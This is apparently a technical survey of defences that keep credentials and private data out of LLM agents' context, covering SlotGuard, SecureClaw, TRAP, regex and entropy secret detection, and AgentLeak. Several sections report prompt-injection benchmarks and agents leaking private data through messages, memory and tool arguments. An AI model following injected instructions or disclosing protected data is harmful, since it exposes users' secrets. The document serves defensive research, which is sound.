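| Tasks completed with | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.6 | Llama 3.3 70B |
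|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93.5% |
| Generic redaction | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Typed placeholders | 38.5% | 20.5% | 21.5% | 31.5% |
| SlotGuard | 89.5% | 98% | 100% | 93.5% |

The typed placeholders did badly even though the system could restore them. They replaced a whole path with a single code, so the model lost the folder names and file extensions it needed to choose a file or build a command. In a smaller test, SlotGuard succeeded on ten of 12 tasks. It succeeded on only six without the visible path endings, and also on six without the made-up credentials.

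Xia and Park also took file paths from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of simulated office work, and asked the models to select the right one. The models did so 87.5% to 95.0% of the time with SlotGuard, 26.9% to 36.9% with typed placeholders, and 0% with generic redaction. The 160 items come from only 40 file references, each placed under four different folders, and selecting a path is much less than completing an office task.

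All these tests depend heavily on file paths, so placeholders would probably harm a ticket agent's performance less than the results suggest. Replacing an email address with `[EMAIL_1]` removes little that such an agent could use, apart from the domain. For a coding agent, the results are a strong argument against replacing every path with `[hidden]`.

#### Values that appear in pieces

For the privacy test, Xia and Park planted 852 credentials in 200 synthetic sessions. When the system kept no links between occurrences, typed placeholders and made-up values each leaked 200 credentials (23.5%), one in every session. These were exactly the credentials that appeared in pieces. No single piece looked like a complete key, but a reader could reassemble them. When the system used the graph to link occurrences, none of the 852 leaked.

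The zero means that SlotGuard handled the patterns Xia and Park had planted. They didn't test it on naturally occurring secrets or against someone trying to reconstruct the hidden values. The graph follows patterns and keywords, and they acknowledge that it doesn't handle paraphrases or longer chains of inference. In a separate set of 24 difficult inputs, SlotGuard failed on one, the path `/root/.ssh/id_rsa`, which is a standard location for a private login key.

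The rules take a median of about 14 microseconds per agent step. The optional local model takes about three quarters of a second, but on 30 test filenames it raised the share of sensitive names found from 40% to 100%.

SlotGuard's trust assumption is a larger limit than its detection errors. If an attacker's instruction causes the model to send a protected file to an outside address through a permitted tool, SlotGuard helps the attacker by restoring the real path. Xia and Park say their system can't stop this kind of theft.

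### SecureClaw: reference IDs with conditions

In *SecureClaw*, Ma and Schmid (2026) assume that an attacker may control the agent completely. Their system therefore controls where a hidden value may go as well as hiding it from the model. A trusted gateway handles reads, and only a separate program, the executor, can carry out external actions.

When a tool returns protected data, the gateway stores the data and gives the agent a reference ID. It records which caller and session may use the ID, when it expires, which version of the data it refers to and which destinations may receive it. The ID comes from a random number and a secret key rather than from the protected value, so an agent can't test guesses about the value against the ID.

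#### Planning summaries

An agent that received only IDs couldn't plan much, so the gateway also returns a short summary. Fixed rules produce this summary without a language model. They keep up to eight items from each list or object and the first 512 characters of each text, replace e-mail addresses, account numbers and web addresses with tokens, and remove some suspicious markup. In Ma and Schmid's example, the agent receives the vendor, amount and due date of an invoice but not the invoice itself.

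Ma and Schmid call the summary declassification, a deliberate release of selected information. To measure how much it releases, they compared the summaries of 122 pairs of inputs, where the two inputs in each pair differed in one sensitive place. Identical summaries give the agent no information about that difference. The summaries were identical in every pair that differed in an e-mail address, account number or web address. They always differed when the change was in a subject line, a name written as plain text, or free text within the first 512 characters. Overall, 35 of the 122 pairs (28.7%) produced different summaries, but this share depends on which pairs Ma and Schmid chose and is a poor guide to any particular task.

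The description of OPS-214 is under 200 characters, so all of it fits within the limit. A summary made by these rules would probably include the sentence about the maple teapot. Reference IDs protect the values they replace, but not sensitive details that the summary includes.

#### The check before an external action

If the agent wants to send the invoice to an approver, it submits a proposal. The action then goes through these steps:

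1. The gateway adds the caller, the session and other context, and writes the complete request in a fixed format. This includes the recipient and the version of the invoice.
2. It computes a keyed hash of the request. The policy engine, which holds the organisation's rules, approves or refuses exactly the request with that hash.
3. The executor computes the hash again. It checks that the approval matches, is recent and hasn't been used before, and that the destination may receive the referenced data.
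4. Only after these checks does the executor replace the ID with the invoice and send it.

If the agent changes the recipient after approval, the hash changes and the executor rejects the action. An attacker who controls the agent can still propose a bad action, and the executor will carry it out if the policy permits it.

#### Benchmark results

Ma and Schmid tested SecureClaw on three benchmarks. AgentDojo hides an attacker's instructions in tool outputs. On Agent Security Bench (ASB), they used five styles of direct prompt injection. AgentLeak tests for leaks between cooperating agents as well as in their answers. The agents in this comparison used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

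| Measure | No defence | SecureClaw |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: successful attacks, 629 cases | 31.48% | 0.64% |
| AgentDojo: tasks completed without an attack, 97 cases | 70.10% | 60.82% |
| ASB: successful attacks, 2,000 cases | 91.65% | 0% |
| ASB: tasks completed under attack | 0.85% | 88.90% |
| AgentLeak: any leak, 496 attacked cases | 93.95% | 3.23% |
| AgentLeak: leak in messages between agents | 92.74% | 0.20% |
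| AgentLeak: leak in shared memory | 51.61% | 0% |

The security results don't seem to depend on the old model. SecureClaw also stopped all 2,000 ASB attacks with each of four other models, including GPT-5.6-Luna. Fifteen of the 16 AgentLeak cases that still leaked did so in the final answer. The four successful AgentDojo attacks used actions that the policy allowed. In three of them, the action targeted the wrong person or lacked context.

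In the AgentDojo tasks without an attack, the agent completed 59 of 97 with reference IDs, instead of 68. Even that result depended on trusted code that turned reference IDs back into the expected text before scoring. In separate runs, turning this conversion off reduced the tasks completed without an attack from 55 to 45 of 97. An organisation that adds reference IDs to existing tools would have to do a similar conversion, because a tool that requires an e-mail address can't use `ref_8f3kq2`.

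#### Reads and writes tested separately

Ma and Schmid turned off the reference IDs and the executor's check, one at a time, on 24 attacked AgentLeak cases to see which problems each prevents.

| Configuration | Leaks in messages between agents | Leaks in shared memory |
|---|---|---|
| Reference IDs and executor check | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Reference IDs only | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Executor check only | 5 of 24 | 2 of 24 |
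| Neither | 6 of 24 | 1 of 24 |

The reference IDs account for almost all of the reduction. The counts are too small to give precise rates, but a result from the main comparison is consistent with this. Faramesh, which checks actions but leaves data in the agent's context, stopped every ASB attack, yet its AgentLeak rate was 93.95%, the same as with no defence.

The executor's check prevents a different kind of harm. It refused all 25 attempts to alter, forge or reuse an approval, and accepted four legitimate requests. In a payment test, it blocked four unauthorised payments that went through when Ma and Schmid turned it off. Hiding a value from the agent can't stop such payments, because the agent can send money to the wrong place without reading an account number.

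### Small miss rates and whole tasks

Reference IDs protect only the fields marked as protected. Ma and Schmid tested an automatic detector that reads a task's privacy instruction and the names and types of its fields, but not their values. Across 996 AgentLeak tasks, it found 44,448 protected fields (99.22%) and missed 351. But it found every protected field in only 879 tasks (88.3%). In each of the other 117, at least one protected field would have reached the agent unmasked.

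The difference arises because one miss is enough to leave a task incompletely protected. There were about 45 protected fields per task (44,799 divided by 996), and the detector missed a share m = 0.78% of them. If the misses were independent, the probability of finding all n fields in a task would be

(1 − m)<sup>n</sup> = 0.9922<sup>45</sup> ≈ 0.70

So if the misses had been independent, only about 70% of the tasks would have been fully protected. The actual share was higher mainly because the misses clustered, averaging three per affected task. Clustering is expected from a detector that reads field names, since a misleading name is likely to cause a miss each time it occurs. Some of the difference may also come from tasks with unusually few or many fields.

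By the same formula, a detector with independent misses could overlook only about one field in 4,500 if it were to detect every protected field in 99% of tasks with 45 such fields each. Ma and Schmid measured the 99.22% on the tasks they used for development, so the detector may perform worse on new data.

They then left protected fields unmasked at random and counted how often a protected value appeared in an answer, a message between agents or shared memory.

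| Protected fields deliberately missed | Attacked tasks that leaked, of 496 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18 (3.6%) |
| 5% | 44 (8.9%) |
| 10% | 65 (13.1%) |
| 20% | 85 (17.1%) |

These rates are much lower than the share of tasks with a missed field. With 45 fields and a 1% miss rate, about 36% of tasks would contain at least one missed field. In most of them, the agent either never read the field or didn't repeat its value. Millstone and colleagues count a failure as soon as protected data enters the context. Counting failures this way would therefore give higher rates wherever the agent had read the field.

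Wrongly marking harmless fields as protected did little damage. When Ma and Schmid did this to up to 20% of the harmless fields, no protected value leaked and the agent still completed about 82% of the tasks. With a cautious detector that used only the schema, there were also no leaks, and the agent completed 85.9% of the tasks. These results support masking a field when in doubt, provided the agent can still work with the replacement. SecureClaw's agents had summaries and IDs that trusted code could turn back into the original values. In Xia and Park's test, agents that received only generic labels failed almost every task.

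### Private fields in document images

A masking program can find a value in a ticket by its field name, but in a scanned passport it must first locate the passport number in an image. *TRAP* (Moon, Nam and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this matters, using 500 cases with synthetic documents such as identity cards, payslips and contracts, as text, images or both. In each case, the agent must pass a private value to a tool, and a separate question asks it to disclose one of the values the task requires. The privacy score is the share of cases in which the agent doesn't disclose the value.

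With the original documents, every model that completed more than 60% of the tasks scored below 27% for privacy. GPT-5 completed 72.2% and scored 12.8%. Privacy instructions in the prompt raised the privacy score but reduced the number of tasks completed.

Moon and colleagues argue that no instruction or training can fully solve this, because a language model gives every possible next piece of text a probability above zero. If each of N steps in an attack has a probability of at least ε of triggering a leak, the probability of at least one leak is at least 1 − (1 − ε)<sup>N</sup>, which approaches 1 as N grows. But if ε were one in a billion, the bound for a million steps would be only 0.1%. The argument would also cover a model that has never received the passport number, since it could produce the right digits by chance. Keeping the number out of the context can't make disclosure impossible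 in this sense, but it limits the model to guessing.

They therefore replaced each private value with a key such as `[PRIVATE_buyer_ein]`, which the agent passes to a tool and the tool turns back into the value. They compared three ways of placing the keys:

- **Oracle** used the correct list of private fields and the source files of the images, so it could locate each value precisely.
- **Practical** used the correct list but had to find the values in the finished image with text-recognition software.
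- **Auto** used text recognition and a language model to decide which text was private.

With Oracle masking, every model tested reached a privacy score of at least 90%, while task accuracy stayed close to its original level. Both measures fell with Practical and Auto masking. Slightly misplaced masks left parts of private values visible and covered text the agent needed. Practical masking started from the correct list, so its losses came from locating the values rather than deciding what was private.

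Even Oracle masking didn't reach 100%. Some values extended beyond the marked area, and some areas were too narrow for a legible key. The agent could also sometimes work out a hidden value from text that Moon and colleagues had left visible on purpose. For example, it could infer a birthdate from a person's age and birth month.

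## Pattern masking: finding credentials in free text

Pattern masking replaces only the strings in a field that look like credentials and leaves the rest readable. Stripping or masking the whole `description` field of OPS-214 would hide the API key and the password, but also the text the agent must summarise.

People leave credentials in such text even when they are looking for them. Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues (*IssueGuard*, 2026) asked 50 software workers to submit issue reports on GitHub and to look for secrets in them. When the participants had to check by eye, 66% missed a secret and submitted it.

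### How a detector recognises a key

Many providers issue keys in a fixed format. The key in OPS-214 starts with `sk_test_`, followed by 24 letters and digits. A regular expression, or regex, is a short formula that describes a set of strings, in this case:

```
\bsk_test_[A-Za-z0-9]{24}\b
```

The part in the middle matches exactly 24 letters or digits. Each `\b` is a word boundary, a place where a letter, digit or underscore meets a different kind of character or the end of the text. Without the boundaries, the rule would also match part of a longer string.

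A detector has a table of such rules. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (Mishra, 2026) examines Mishra's own scanner, which has 43 rules. Seven match fixed structures, such as the first line of a private key file. Another 12 match a string only if a particular word, such as `aws_secret`, appears next to it.

Nearby words help most with credentials that have no prefix. An AWS secret key is 40 random-looking characters, so it is hard to identify without a word like "secret" in front of it. The first version of Mishra's test stored every credential in a variable called `SECRET`, and the scanner found all of them because its general keyword rules matched the variable's name. This hid faults in the rules for specific keys, which appeared once Mishra renamed the variable `cfg_value`.

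Some credentials also end with a checksum, a few characters calculated from the others. GitHub introduced access tokens of this kind in 2021. The detector repeats the calculation and compares the result with the checksum. If the checksum is 32 bits long, fewer than one random string in four billion passes. This removes nearly all false matches, but it also rejects a real token with one mistyped character, and most of that token is still worth hiding. The detector can't use this test on the key in OPS-214, which has no checksum.

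#### Measuring randomness

For strings in no known format, a detector can measure how evenly the characters are spread. The usual measure is Shannon entropy, in bits per character:

H = −Σ p<sub>i</sub> log<sub>2</sub> p<sub>i</sub>

Here p<sub>i</sub> is the share of the string that consists of character i. In `DUMMYKEY0000DUMMYKEY0000`, a third of the characters are zeros, M and Y make up a sixth each, and D, U, K and E a twelfth each. The formula gives 2.58 bits.

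| String | Entropy per character |
|---|---|
| `aaaaaaaa` | 0 |
| `DUMMYKEY0000DUMMYKEY0000` | 2.58 |
| `maple teapot` | 2.92 |
| Any 24 characters that are all different | 4.58 |

A random key of 24 letters and digits usually scores a little over 4, so a threshold of 3.5 would catch most such keys. It would miss the password and the dummy key, which is far more regular than a real key. It would also catch harmless strings such as Git commit IDs, the 40-character codes that identify versions of a program. These typically score about 3.7, and tickets about software contain many of them.

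Mishra's scanner therefore uses entropy only as a fallback, for strings that no named rule has matched. These strings must also be in quotation marks and at least 20 characters long. That suits source code, where programmers put text values in quotation marks, but people writing tickets rarely put quotation marks around keys.

### The description after masking

The `sk_test_` rule matches in OPS-214, and the boundary replaces the key with a label:

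> The nightly export has failed since Monday. I tested it with this API key: [API_KEY]. If the server refuses the key, log in as admin, the password is still maple teapot.

The agent can still summarise the problem, including the fact that the reporter tried a key. The password remains because "maple teapot" has no prefix, no fixed length and no unusual spread of characters. A keyword rule might hide the word after "password is", but here that word is "still", so the agent would read "the password is [PASSWORD] maple teapot". Hiding the next three words would cover this password, but it would also remove "too short for" from "the password is too short for the new policy".

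Masking hides the key only from the model. Anyone with access to the ticket can still read the key, so somebody should cancel it and issue a new one. If the key still works, alerting the security team is as important as masking. Errico and colleagues recommend scanning every tool response and sending the team an alert when the scan finds a secret.

### When two rules match the same text

Suppose another ticket contains the address of a database, including a login:

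```
postgres://reports:teal!kettle@db.example.com/billing
```

In a database address containing `://reports:teal!kettle@db.example.com`, the user is `reports` and the password is `teal!kettle`. A rule for database addresses hides the text between the second colon and the `@`. A simple rule for e-mail addresses accepts letters, digits, dots and hyphens before an `@`, so it matches `kettle@db.example.com`. The two matches overlap, so the text that gets hidden depends on which rule runs first.

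| Order | Result |
|---|---|
| Database rule, then e-mail rule | `postgres://reports:[PASSWORD]@db.example.com/billing` |
| E-mail rule, then database rule | `postgres://reports:teal![EMAIL]/billing` |

In the second case, the e-mail rule removes the `@` that the database rule needs. Half the password stays visible, and the agent loses the name of the database server.

*SDLog* (Aghili, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured how the order of regexes affects detection in 32,000 log lines from 16 systems. The study ran the best available regex for each of eight kinds of sensitive data in 500 random orders. Depending on the order, the pipeline found and correctly labelled between 9.4% and 99.2% of web addresses. For IP addresses, the share stayed at 85.1%. The pipeline probably missed web addresses because the regex for file paths also matches the part after the server's name. The study counted a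 web address with the wrong label as a miss, so the pipeline may still have hidden much of the text in the worst runs.

Millstone and colleagues make the result independent of the order in which somebody happened to list the rules. In their prototype, a policy names the fields to scan and the categories of pattern to search for, and the boundary then follows three conventions:

- It sorts the rules by a key fixed in the connector schema and always runs them in that sequence.
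- The replacement text can't trigger a later rule. `[PASSWORD]` meets this condition in the example because the e-mail rule doesn't accept a bracket before the `@`. The plain word `HIDDEN` would not, because `HIDDEN@db.example.com` looks like an e-mail address.
- If one rule hides a value completely and another would leave part of it visible, such as the last four characters of a key, the complete redaction wins.

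Applying the rules in a fixed order makes the result repeatable, so a developer can test the rules and an auditor can reproduce what the agent received. But a bad order would leave half of the database password visible every time, and no order will mask a credential like "maple teapot" if none of the rules matches it.

Adding a rule can reveal more of a credential. With only the database rule, a boundary hides all of `teal!kettle`, but placing an e-mail rule ahead of it exposes `teal!`. Millstone and colleagues prove that adding a restriction can't give the agent more data for stripping and several other controls, but they exclude pattern masking from the proof and label it "best effort".

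A boundary could avoid much of the problem by running every rule on the original text, then hiding every character that any rule matched. In the example, this would remove both the password and the server's name. The agent would lose some useful text, but one rule could no longer prevent another from finding a match.

### Missed credentials and false alarms

Recall is the share of credentials that a detector finds, and precision is the share of its matches that are credentials. At the tool boundary, a detector with low recall lets secrets through, and one with low precision masks text that the agent needs.

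Suppose an agent receives 10,000 tool outputs, and 2% of them contain one credential each. The detector finds 90% of the credentials and raises a false alarm on 1% of the clean outputs.

| | One credential | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked | 180 | 98 | 278 |
| Passed unchanged | 20 | 9,702 | 9,722 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

So 20 credentials reach the model, and the boundary alters 98 outputs that had nothing to hide. Precision is 180 out of 278, or 65%. In general, for recall r, false alarm rate f and a share π of outputs with a credential:

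precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

If only 0.2% of the outputs contained a credential, the same detector would have a precision of about 15%. Precision measured on one collection of text is therefore a poor guide to precision on another where secrets are rarer.

As with the protected fields in Ma and Schmid's test, small miss rates add up when one output contains many secrets. If a detector finds each credential with a probability of 95%, a log contains ten of them and the misses are independent, the chance of at least one miss is

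1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.40

A regex usually catches either all credentials of a given type or none of them. Mishra compared three scanners on ten types of credential, and each scanner found either every sample of a type or none. If a log repeats one key ten times, then, usually all ten copies will be masked or all ten exposed. This also makes average recall hard to interpret. A detector with 95% recall could always miss one type in 20, and an organisation that mainly uses that type would get little protection.

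### Measured accuracy on issue reports

The closest measurements to a ticket system come from work on IssueGuard, a browser extension that warns people before they post a secret. Rahman and colleagues used 761 regexes to extract 54,148 candidate strings from GitHub issue reports. They labelled 5,881 of these as real secrets. The rest included placeholders, redacted values and dummy keys.

IssueGuard first uses regexes to find candidate credentials. CodeBERT, a small language model trained on code and ordinary text, then classifies each candidate as real or not, using up to 200 characters of context. The researchers compared IssueGuard with Gitleaks and TruffleHog, two widely used pattern-based scanners.

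| Detector | Text | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gitleaks | Issue reports | 49.1% | 90.2% |
| TruffleHog | Issue reports | 55.4% | 93.9% |
| IssueGuard | Issue reports | 92.5% | 92.9% |
| IssueGuard | 178 other GitHub repositories | 51.0% | 86.7% |

On the first set of reports, the language model removed most of the false alarms with little or no loss of recall. On the other repositories, about half of its alarms were false. An organisation with its own style of ticket will probably see results closer to those in the last row.

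A precision of 50% is less harmful at the boundary than it sounds, because many of the false matches are placeholders and dummy keys, and masking those does an agent little harm. Masking commit IDs and order numbers is more harmful, because the agent may need them for its next call.

The recall figures are almost certainly too high for credentials in free text. Rahman and colleagues could label a secret only if one of their 761 regexes had extracted it, so a password written as ordinary words might never have entered the benchmark. For the same reason, running the regexes alone gave a recall of 100%.

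A scanner's detection rate can depend heavily on the text and benchmark. TruffleHog found 93.9% of the secrets in the issue reports, but *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) reports that it found only 71 of 194 credentials (36.6%) in live web applications. That was still the best result among the conventional scanners. SecretSifter, a detector designed for running applications, found 77.8% of the same credentials.

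Larger language models can be better at separating real secrets from false candidates. *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025) reports an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 98.5% for a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained for this task. But half of the 3,000 candidates in that test were real secrets. If precision and recall were both 98.5%, the model wrongly flagged about 1.5% of the harmless candidates. At that rate, its precision would fall to about 57% in a stream where only one candidate in 50 is real. The test candidates were also found by regexes, and in source code rather than tickets.

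To propose items that no regex matches, a model has to read the whole text, as SlotGuard's optional detector does, rather than only judge the candidates a regex finds.

### Measured accuracy on logs

Aghili and colleagues searched 185 articles for regexes used on software logs and asked three large companies for theirs. They found 41, including 17 for IP addresses, and tested each one. The F1 scores for IP addresses ranged from 0% to 88.5%. One regex for MAC addresses, which identify network devices, matched nothing because it required the address to be the only text on the line. Removing that condition raised its F1 to 99.4%.

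Even the best rules did badly on values without a fixed form, with a top F1 of 47.3% for usernames and 38.1% for IDs. Aghili and colleagues trained CodeBERT to find the same data and tested it each time on a system that wasn't in its training data. Precision was 94.6% and recall was 91.2%, though recall ranged from 49.9% on Mac logs to 100% on two other systems. After training on 100 examples from the target system, the model found 99.5% of the sensitive items. Labelling 100 log lines takes an afternoon, so any organisation that uses such a model can make this improvement with little effort.

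None of these items were passwords or API keys. The results support the general point that regexes work well on rigid formats and poorly on loose ones, but they don't measure how well regexes find credentials in logs.

### Small faults in a rule

In Mishra's test, a single character could determine whether a rule worked. Mishra generated credentials from 24 of the scanner's own regexes and placed them in 12 contexts, such as a quoted value, a web address or a configuration file. In ten contexts, the correct rule found at least 99.7% of them. When the credential ended in a hyphen, the rate fell to 52.3%. The fallback caught another 23.2%, and the scanner missed the remaining 24.5%.

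The cause was the `\b` at the end of five rules. A hyphen isn't a letter, digit or underscore, so there is no word boundary between a final hyphen and a quotation mark. Rules that require an exact length then fail to match the key. Rules with a variable length usually match everything before the hyphen. A scanner would then report an incomplete key, but the error is nearly harmless in masking because only the hyphen stays visible.

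How often a final hyphen causes the scanner to miss a credential depends on the type of credential. Keys for SendGrid, an e-mail service, end in one of 64 equally likely characters, including the hyphen, so the scanner would silently miss one key in 64. The most common type of JSON Web Token, a signed login token, is unaffected because it can never end in a hyphen.

Mishra repaired the five rules by requiring only that the character after a credential is not a letter, digit or underscore. An earlier repair seemed as sensible but made two of the rules fail completely in a case they had handled before. Gitleaks had a different fault. It allowed only a fixed list of characters after a credential, which affected six of the nine credential types it detected.

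The contexts in this test all come from code and configuration. The key in OPS-214 is followed by a full stop, and others might be followed by a comma or a closing bracket. Anyone who adapts a scanner for tickets should also test those endings.

### ToolMinimize: patterns followed by semantic rules

The detector in *ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) also tries to find sensitive text that has no recognisable form. It scans the arguments an agent sends to a tool, not the tool's output, and it targets personal data rather than credentials. In the paper's opening example, a user asks about the weather near an oncologist, and the agent sends the weather service the full name and address of a cancer centre. ToolMinimize reduces the location to "New York, NY".

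Its first stage combines over 40 regexes with rules that extract entities such as places. The second stage applies semantic rules. It looks up the names of sensitive institutions, infers a subject from a profession ("bankruptcy attorney" suggests financial trouble), and checks for revealing combinations of fields. Li and Xu counted what each part added on 60 scenarios:

| Detector | Items detected |
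|---|---|
| Regexes only | 290 |
| Regexes and entity rules | 460 |
| With the semantic rules | 464 |

The semantic rules added only four items, so nearly all the gain came from the entity rules. Recall was 43.5% for direct identifiers, a category that includes e-mail addresses, phone numbers and social security numbers. Adding a statistical model that recognises names increased recall to 73.9% and added 26 milliseconds to each call. On 20 harmless scenarios, the detector raised a false alarm in four, and ToolMinimize changed the text in two.

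A boundary could run the same kind of detector on tool outputs, but these rates might not hold, because an argument is usually a short phrase written by the model, while a tool output may be a long log. Length also affects speed. The median delay was under two milliseconds, but the slowest 1% of calls took more than ten seconds until Li and Xu added a two-second limit. An operator must decide what happens when a scan reaches the limit, because passing the text on unscanned would let a long enough output bypass the detector.

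### Searching for secrets the organisation already knows

All these detectors identify likely credentials by the form of a string or its surroundings. An organisation that keeps its credentials in a central store can also search for the exact values. Build systems such as GitHub Actions do this in their logs and replace each registered secret with asterisks.

If the admin password is in the store, the boundary will find "maple teapot" in OPS-214 without any rule about what passwords look like. A long random key will almost never produce a false match, but a short password will. If an organisation's password were "summer", the boundary would remove that word from every ticket that mentions it. The organisation could exclude short values from the search, but changing the password would be better.

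The list covers only registered secrets, so it omits a customer's own key pasted into a ticket or a password an employee created yesterday. The match must also be exact, so a line break in the middle of a key causes a miss.

| Text in a ticket | Regexes | List of known secrets | Regexes with a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The API key in OPS-214 | Found | Found if registered | Found if the model judges it real |
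| "maple teapot" | Missed | Found if registered | Missed unless a regex proposes it |
| A customer's key in a known format | Found | Missed | Probably found |
| A Git commit ID | Masked if a rule relies on randomness | Left alone | Probably left alone |

The list is a risk, because a boundary that holds every credential is an attractive target. The boundary can instead store a keyed hash of each credential, hash each stretch of text of the right length with the same key, and look for matches. An attacker who stole both the hashes and the hashing key could still test guesses at weak passwords, but could not recover long random credentials.

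Regexes and exact matching against a list of registered secrets miss different things, and both take little compute, so there is little reason not to use both. The exact match should run first, because a regex might replace part of a registered secret, and the exact match would then fail on what remained.

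## Where pattern masking fails

Pattern masking fails open, meaning that it lets through any text that no rule matches, whereas a field-stripping allowlist removes every field that isn't listed. When the masking step misses a key in a ticket, it reports no error, and its records look the same as if the ticket had never contained one.

Better rules close some of these gaps, but several have other causes, and most fixes take extra time or remove useful text.

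### Secrets that look like ordinary text

The password in OPS-214 is two English words, so it has no distinctive pattern for a rule to match. Sensitive file names such as `layoff_bob.pdf` have the same problem, because they look like ordinary file names and only their meaning reveals anything sensitive.

A small local model like SlotGuard's can find such names, but it would delay an agent that makes 40 tool calls by half a minute. A model that reads the whole text can also flag harmless phrases. It also reads the same untrusted tickets as the agent, so instructions hidden in a ticket could mislead it too.

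An easier remedy is to add a separate field for credentials to the ticket form, which the boundary can strip without having to recognise what it contains. But this depends on the people who write tickets, and Rahman and colleagues found that they often overlook secrets. A separate field would probably reduce the number of passwords in descriptions but not eliminate them.

### Key formats newer than the rules

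A detector can't recognise a new kind of key until somebody writes a rule for it. Mishra found that scanners usually catch either every key of a type or none, so the detection rate for a new format is likely to be close to zero at first. Providers change their formats, and public rule sets are unlikely to include a format that an organisation invented for its own systems.

If five tool outputs a day contain the new kind of key and the rule arrives after 60 days, about 300 outputs will have reached the model unmasked, and the boundary will have no record of them.

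Regular updates shorten the delay. A daily test helps more, because it also catches broken masking rules. The operator keeps a ticket containing a dummy key of every type the organisation uses, reads it through the boundary each day, and raises an alarm if any key comes back unmasked. The test takes little computing, but somebody must keep the list of key types up to date.

The boundary could instead mask every long, random-looking string unless a rule marks it as harmless. This would catch many new formats as soon as they appear, but it would also hide commit IDs and order numbers. An agent that only summarises complaints could work without those, but one that investigates software faults probably couldn't.

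### Values in pieces or in another form

A search for an exact value fails if the text contains only part of the value, or all of it in a different encoding. GitHub documents this problem for Actions build logs. Its *About secrets* page says that Actions automatically redacts stored secrets when a build prints them, and that users should register any other sensitive value themselves. Its *Secrets reference* advises against using structured data as a secret, to help ensure that redaction works.

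GitHub's *Unmasked Secret Exposure* explains one way masking can fail. Suppose a team stores a user name and password as one JSON object in a single secret. The runner, the program that carries out the build, masks the object as a whole. If a build step then extracts the password, the runner doesn't mask it because it has no record of that shorter value. GitHub gives this fault a security severity of 9.0.

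Tool outputs can also split sensitive values. A configuration tool may return a database login in several fields, and a log tool may return a long file over several responses, cutting a key in two. Split credentials accounted for the entire 23.5% leak rate in Xia and Park's test.

One remedy is to register each part of a secret and its common encodings as values to search for. With four versions of each, 500 secrets would produce 2,000 values, which a computer can search for easily. But some parts are ordinary words, such as the user name "admin", which the boundary would then mask in every ticket, and no list can include every encoding.

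SlotGuard keeps a record that links related values throughout a session, so it can catch pieces that arrive separately. But the boundary must then store sensitive data between calls and delete it at the right time. GitHub's advice avoids both problems by having teams store each value as a separate secret, so the runner can mask each one. This works for an organisation's own credentials but not for data a customer pastes into a ticket.

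### Facts restated in other words

A key is useful only if somebody copies it exactly, but a diagnosis or a salary is just as sensitive when paraphrased, and a search for the original text won't find the paraphrase.

To measure how much this matters, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) wrote 1,000 scenarios for the *AgentLeak* benchmark, 250 each in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. The typical scenario contains 29 private fields, and the task needs only three of them. Experts in each domain decided which fields were necessary, and the benchmark counts a leak when any other private field appears where it shouldn't.

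Five models from 2024 ran each scenario both as a single agent and as a coordinator delegating work to a second agent. After 21 exclusions, 4,979 paired runs remained.

The benchmark looks for leaks in three stages, which El Yagoubi and colleagues call tiers:

1. A text search looks for unique marker strings planted in the private data.
2. Pattern rules look for known formats, such as social security numbers, card numbers and diagnosis codes.
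3. A small language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, judges whether the text discloses a private fact in other words.

Each leak counts only for the first tier that finds it. El Yagoubi and colleagues also tested the tiers on 1,000 separate pieces of text.

| Detector | Leaks credited to the added tier | Precision on the test texts | Recall on the test texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markers only | 18 | 100% | 8.0% |
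| Markers and patterns | 24 | 98.9% | 18.0% |
| All three tiers | 184 | 95.2% | 93.4% |

In 184 of 226 cases, the agents had rephrased the information. They wrote that a patient "is being treated for diabetes" instead of giving the diagnosis code, or that a balance exceeded $50,000 instead of giving the exact amount.

These 226 cases are a small part of the total, since about 3,400 runs leaked in at least one place, and the shares might differ across all of them. But the language model's judgements seem fairly reliable, since an expert reviewed 100 detected leaks and confirmed 94.

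The recall of 18% is also a poor estimate of how well regexes find API keys, because much of the private data was medical, financial and legal facts, which have no fixed format, and the markers were artificial. The recall of about 90% in the previous section's tests is a better estimate for keys in issue reports, though those tests have limitations too.

People also restate facts in tickets. A support worker who reads "Legal is reviewing the contract" may write "the lawyers are involved" in the description, and no pattern will connect the two. But an agent can paraphrase only what it has received, so stripping the original field when the task doesn't need it prevents some of these leaks.

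If it does, a language model could check each text for private facts. How much this disrupts the agent depends on the threshold at which the model flags a text. On 200 labelled texts, at the lowest threshold El Yagoubi and colleagues tried, the model missed 2.8% of leaks and flagged 12.4% of harmless texts, while at the highest it missed 21.3% and flagged 1.2%. They chose a threshold between these, at which the full three-tier detector flagged 4.8% of harmless texts in the larger test.

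At that rate, nearly three in four alarms would be false if only 2% of tool outputs contained a private fact. Every tool output would also need another model call. This may be acceptable for an agent that handles medical records, but it would be excessive for one that sorts printer faults.

### Places that no filter covers

A detector protects only the text that passes through it. El Yagoubi and colleagues identified seven channels through which an agent system can leak data and measured five across all the models they tested.

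| Channel | Share of runs that leaked | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 27.2% | 4,979 runs |
| Messages between agents | 68.8% | 4,979 runs |
| Shared memory | 46.7% | 4,979 runs |
| Arguments sent to tools | 62% to 86%, depending on the model | 100 scenarios per model |
| Logs | Higher than for tool arguments | 100 scenarios per model |
| Tool outputs | No rate | Demonstration |
| Files the agents create | No rate | Demonstration |

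The first three rows are for pairs of agents. Their final answers leaked less often than those of single agents (27.2% against 43.2%), but 68.9% of their runs leaked somewhere. In 2,076 runs, a message or the shared memory contained private data but the final answer did not, so checking only the final answer would have missed the leak. These were 41.7% of all runs and about 60% of the runs that leaked.

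How serious these leaks are depends on who can read the internal channels. El Yagoubi and colleagues count any unnecessary sharing as a leak, even between two agents on the same company's computers, but they don't claim that every case is a breach. However, messages often end up in logs, and memory may last for months, so internal data may still be exposed later.

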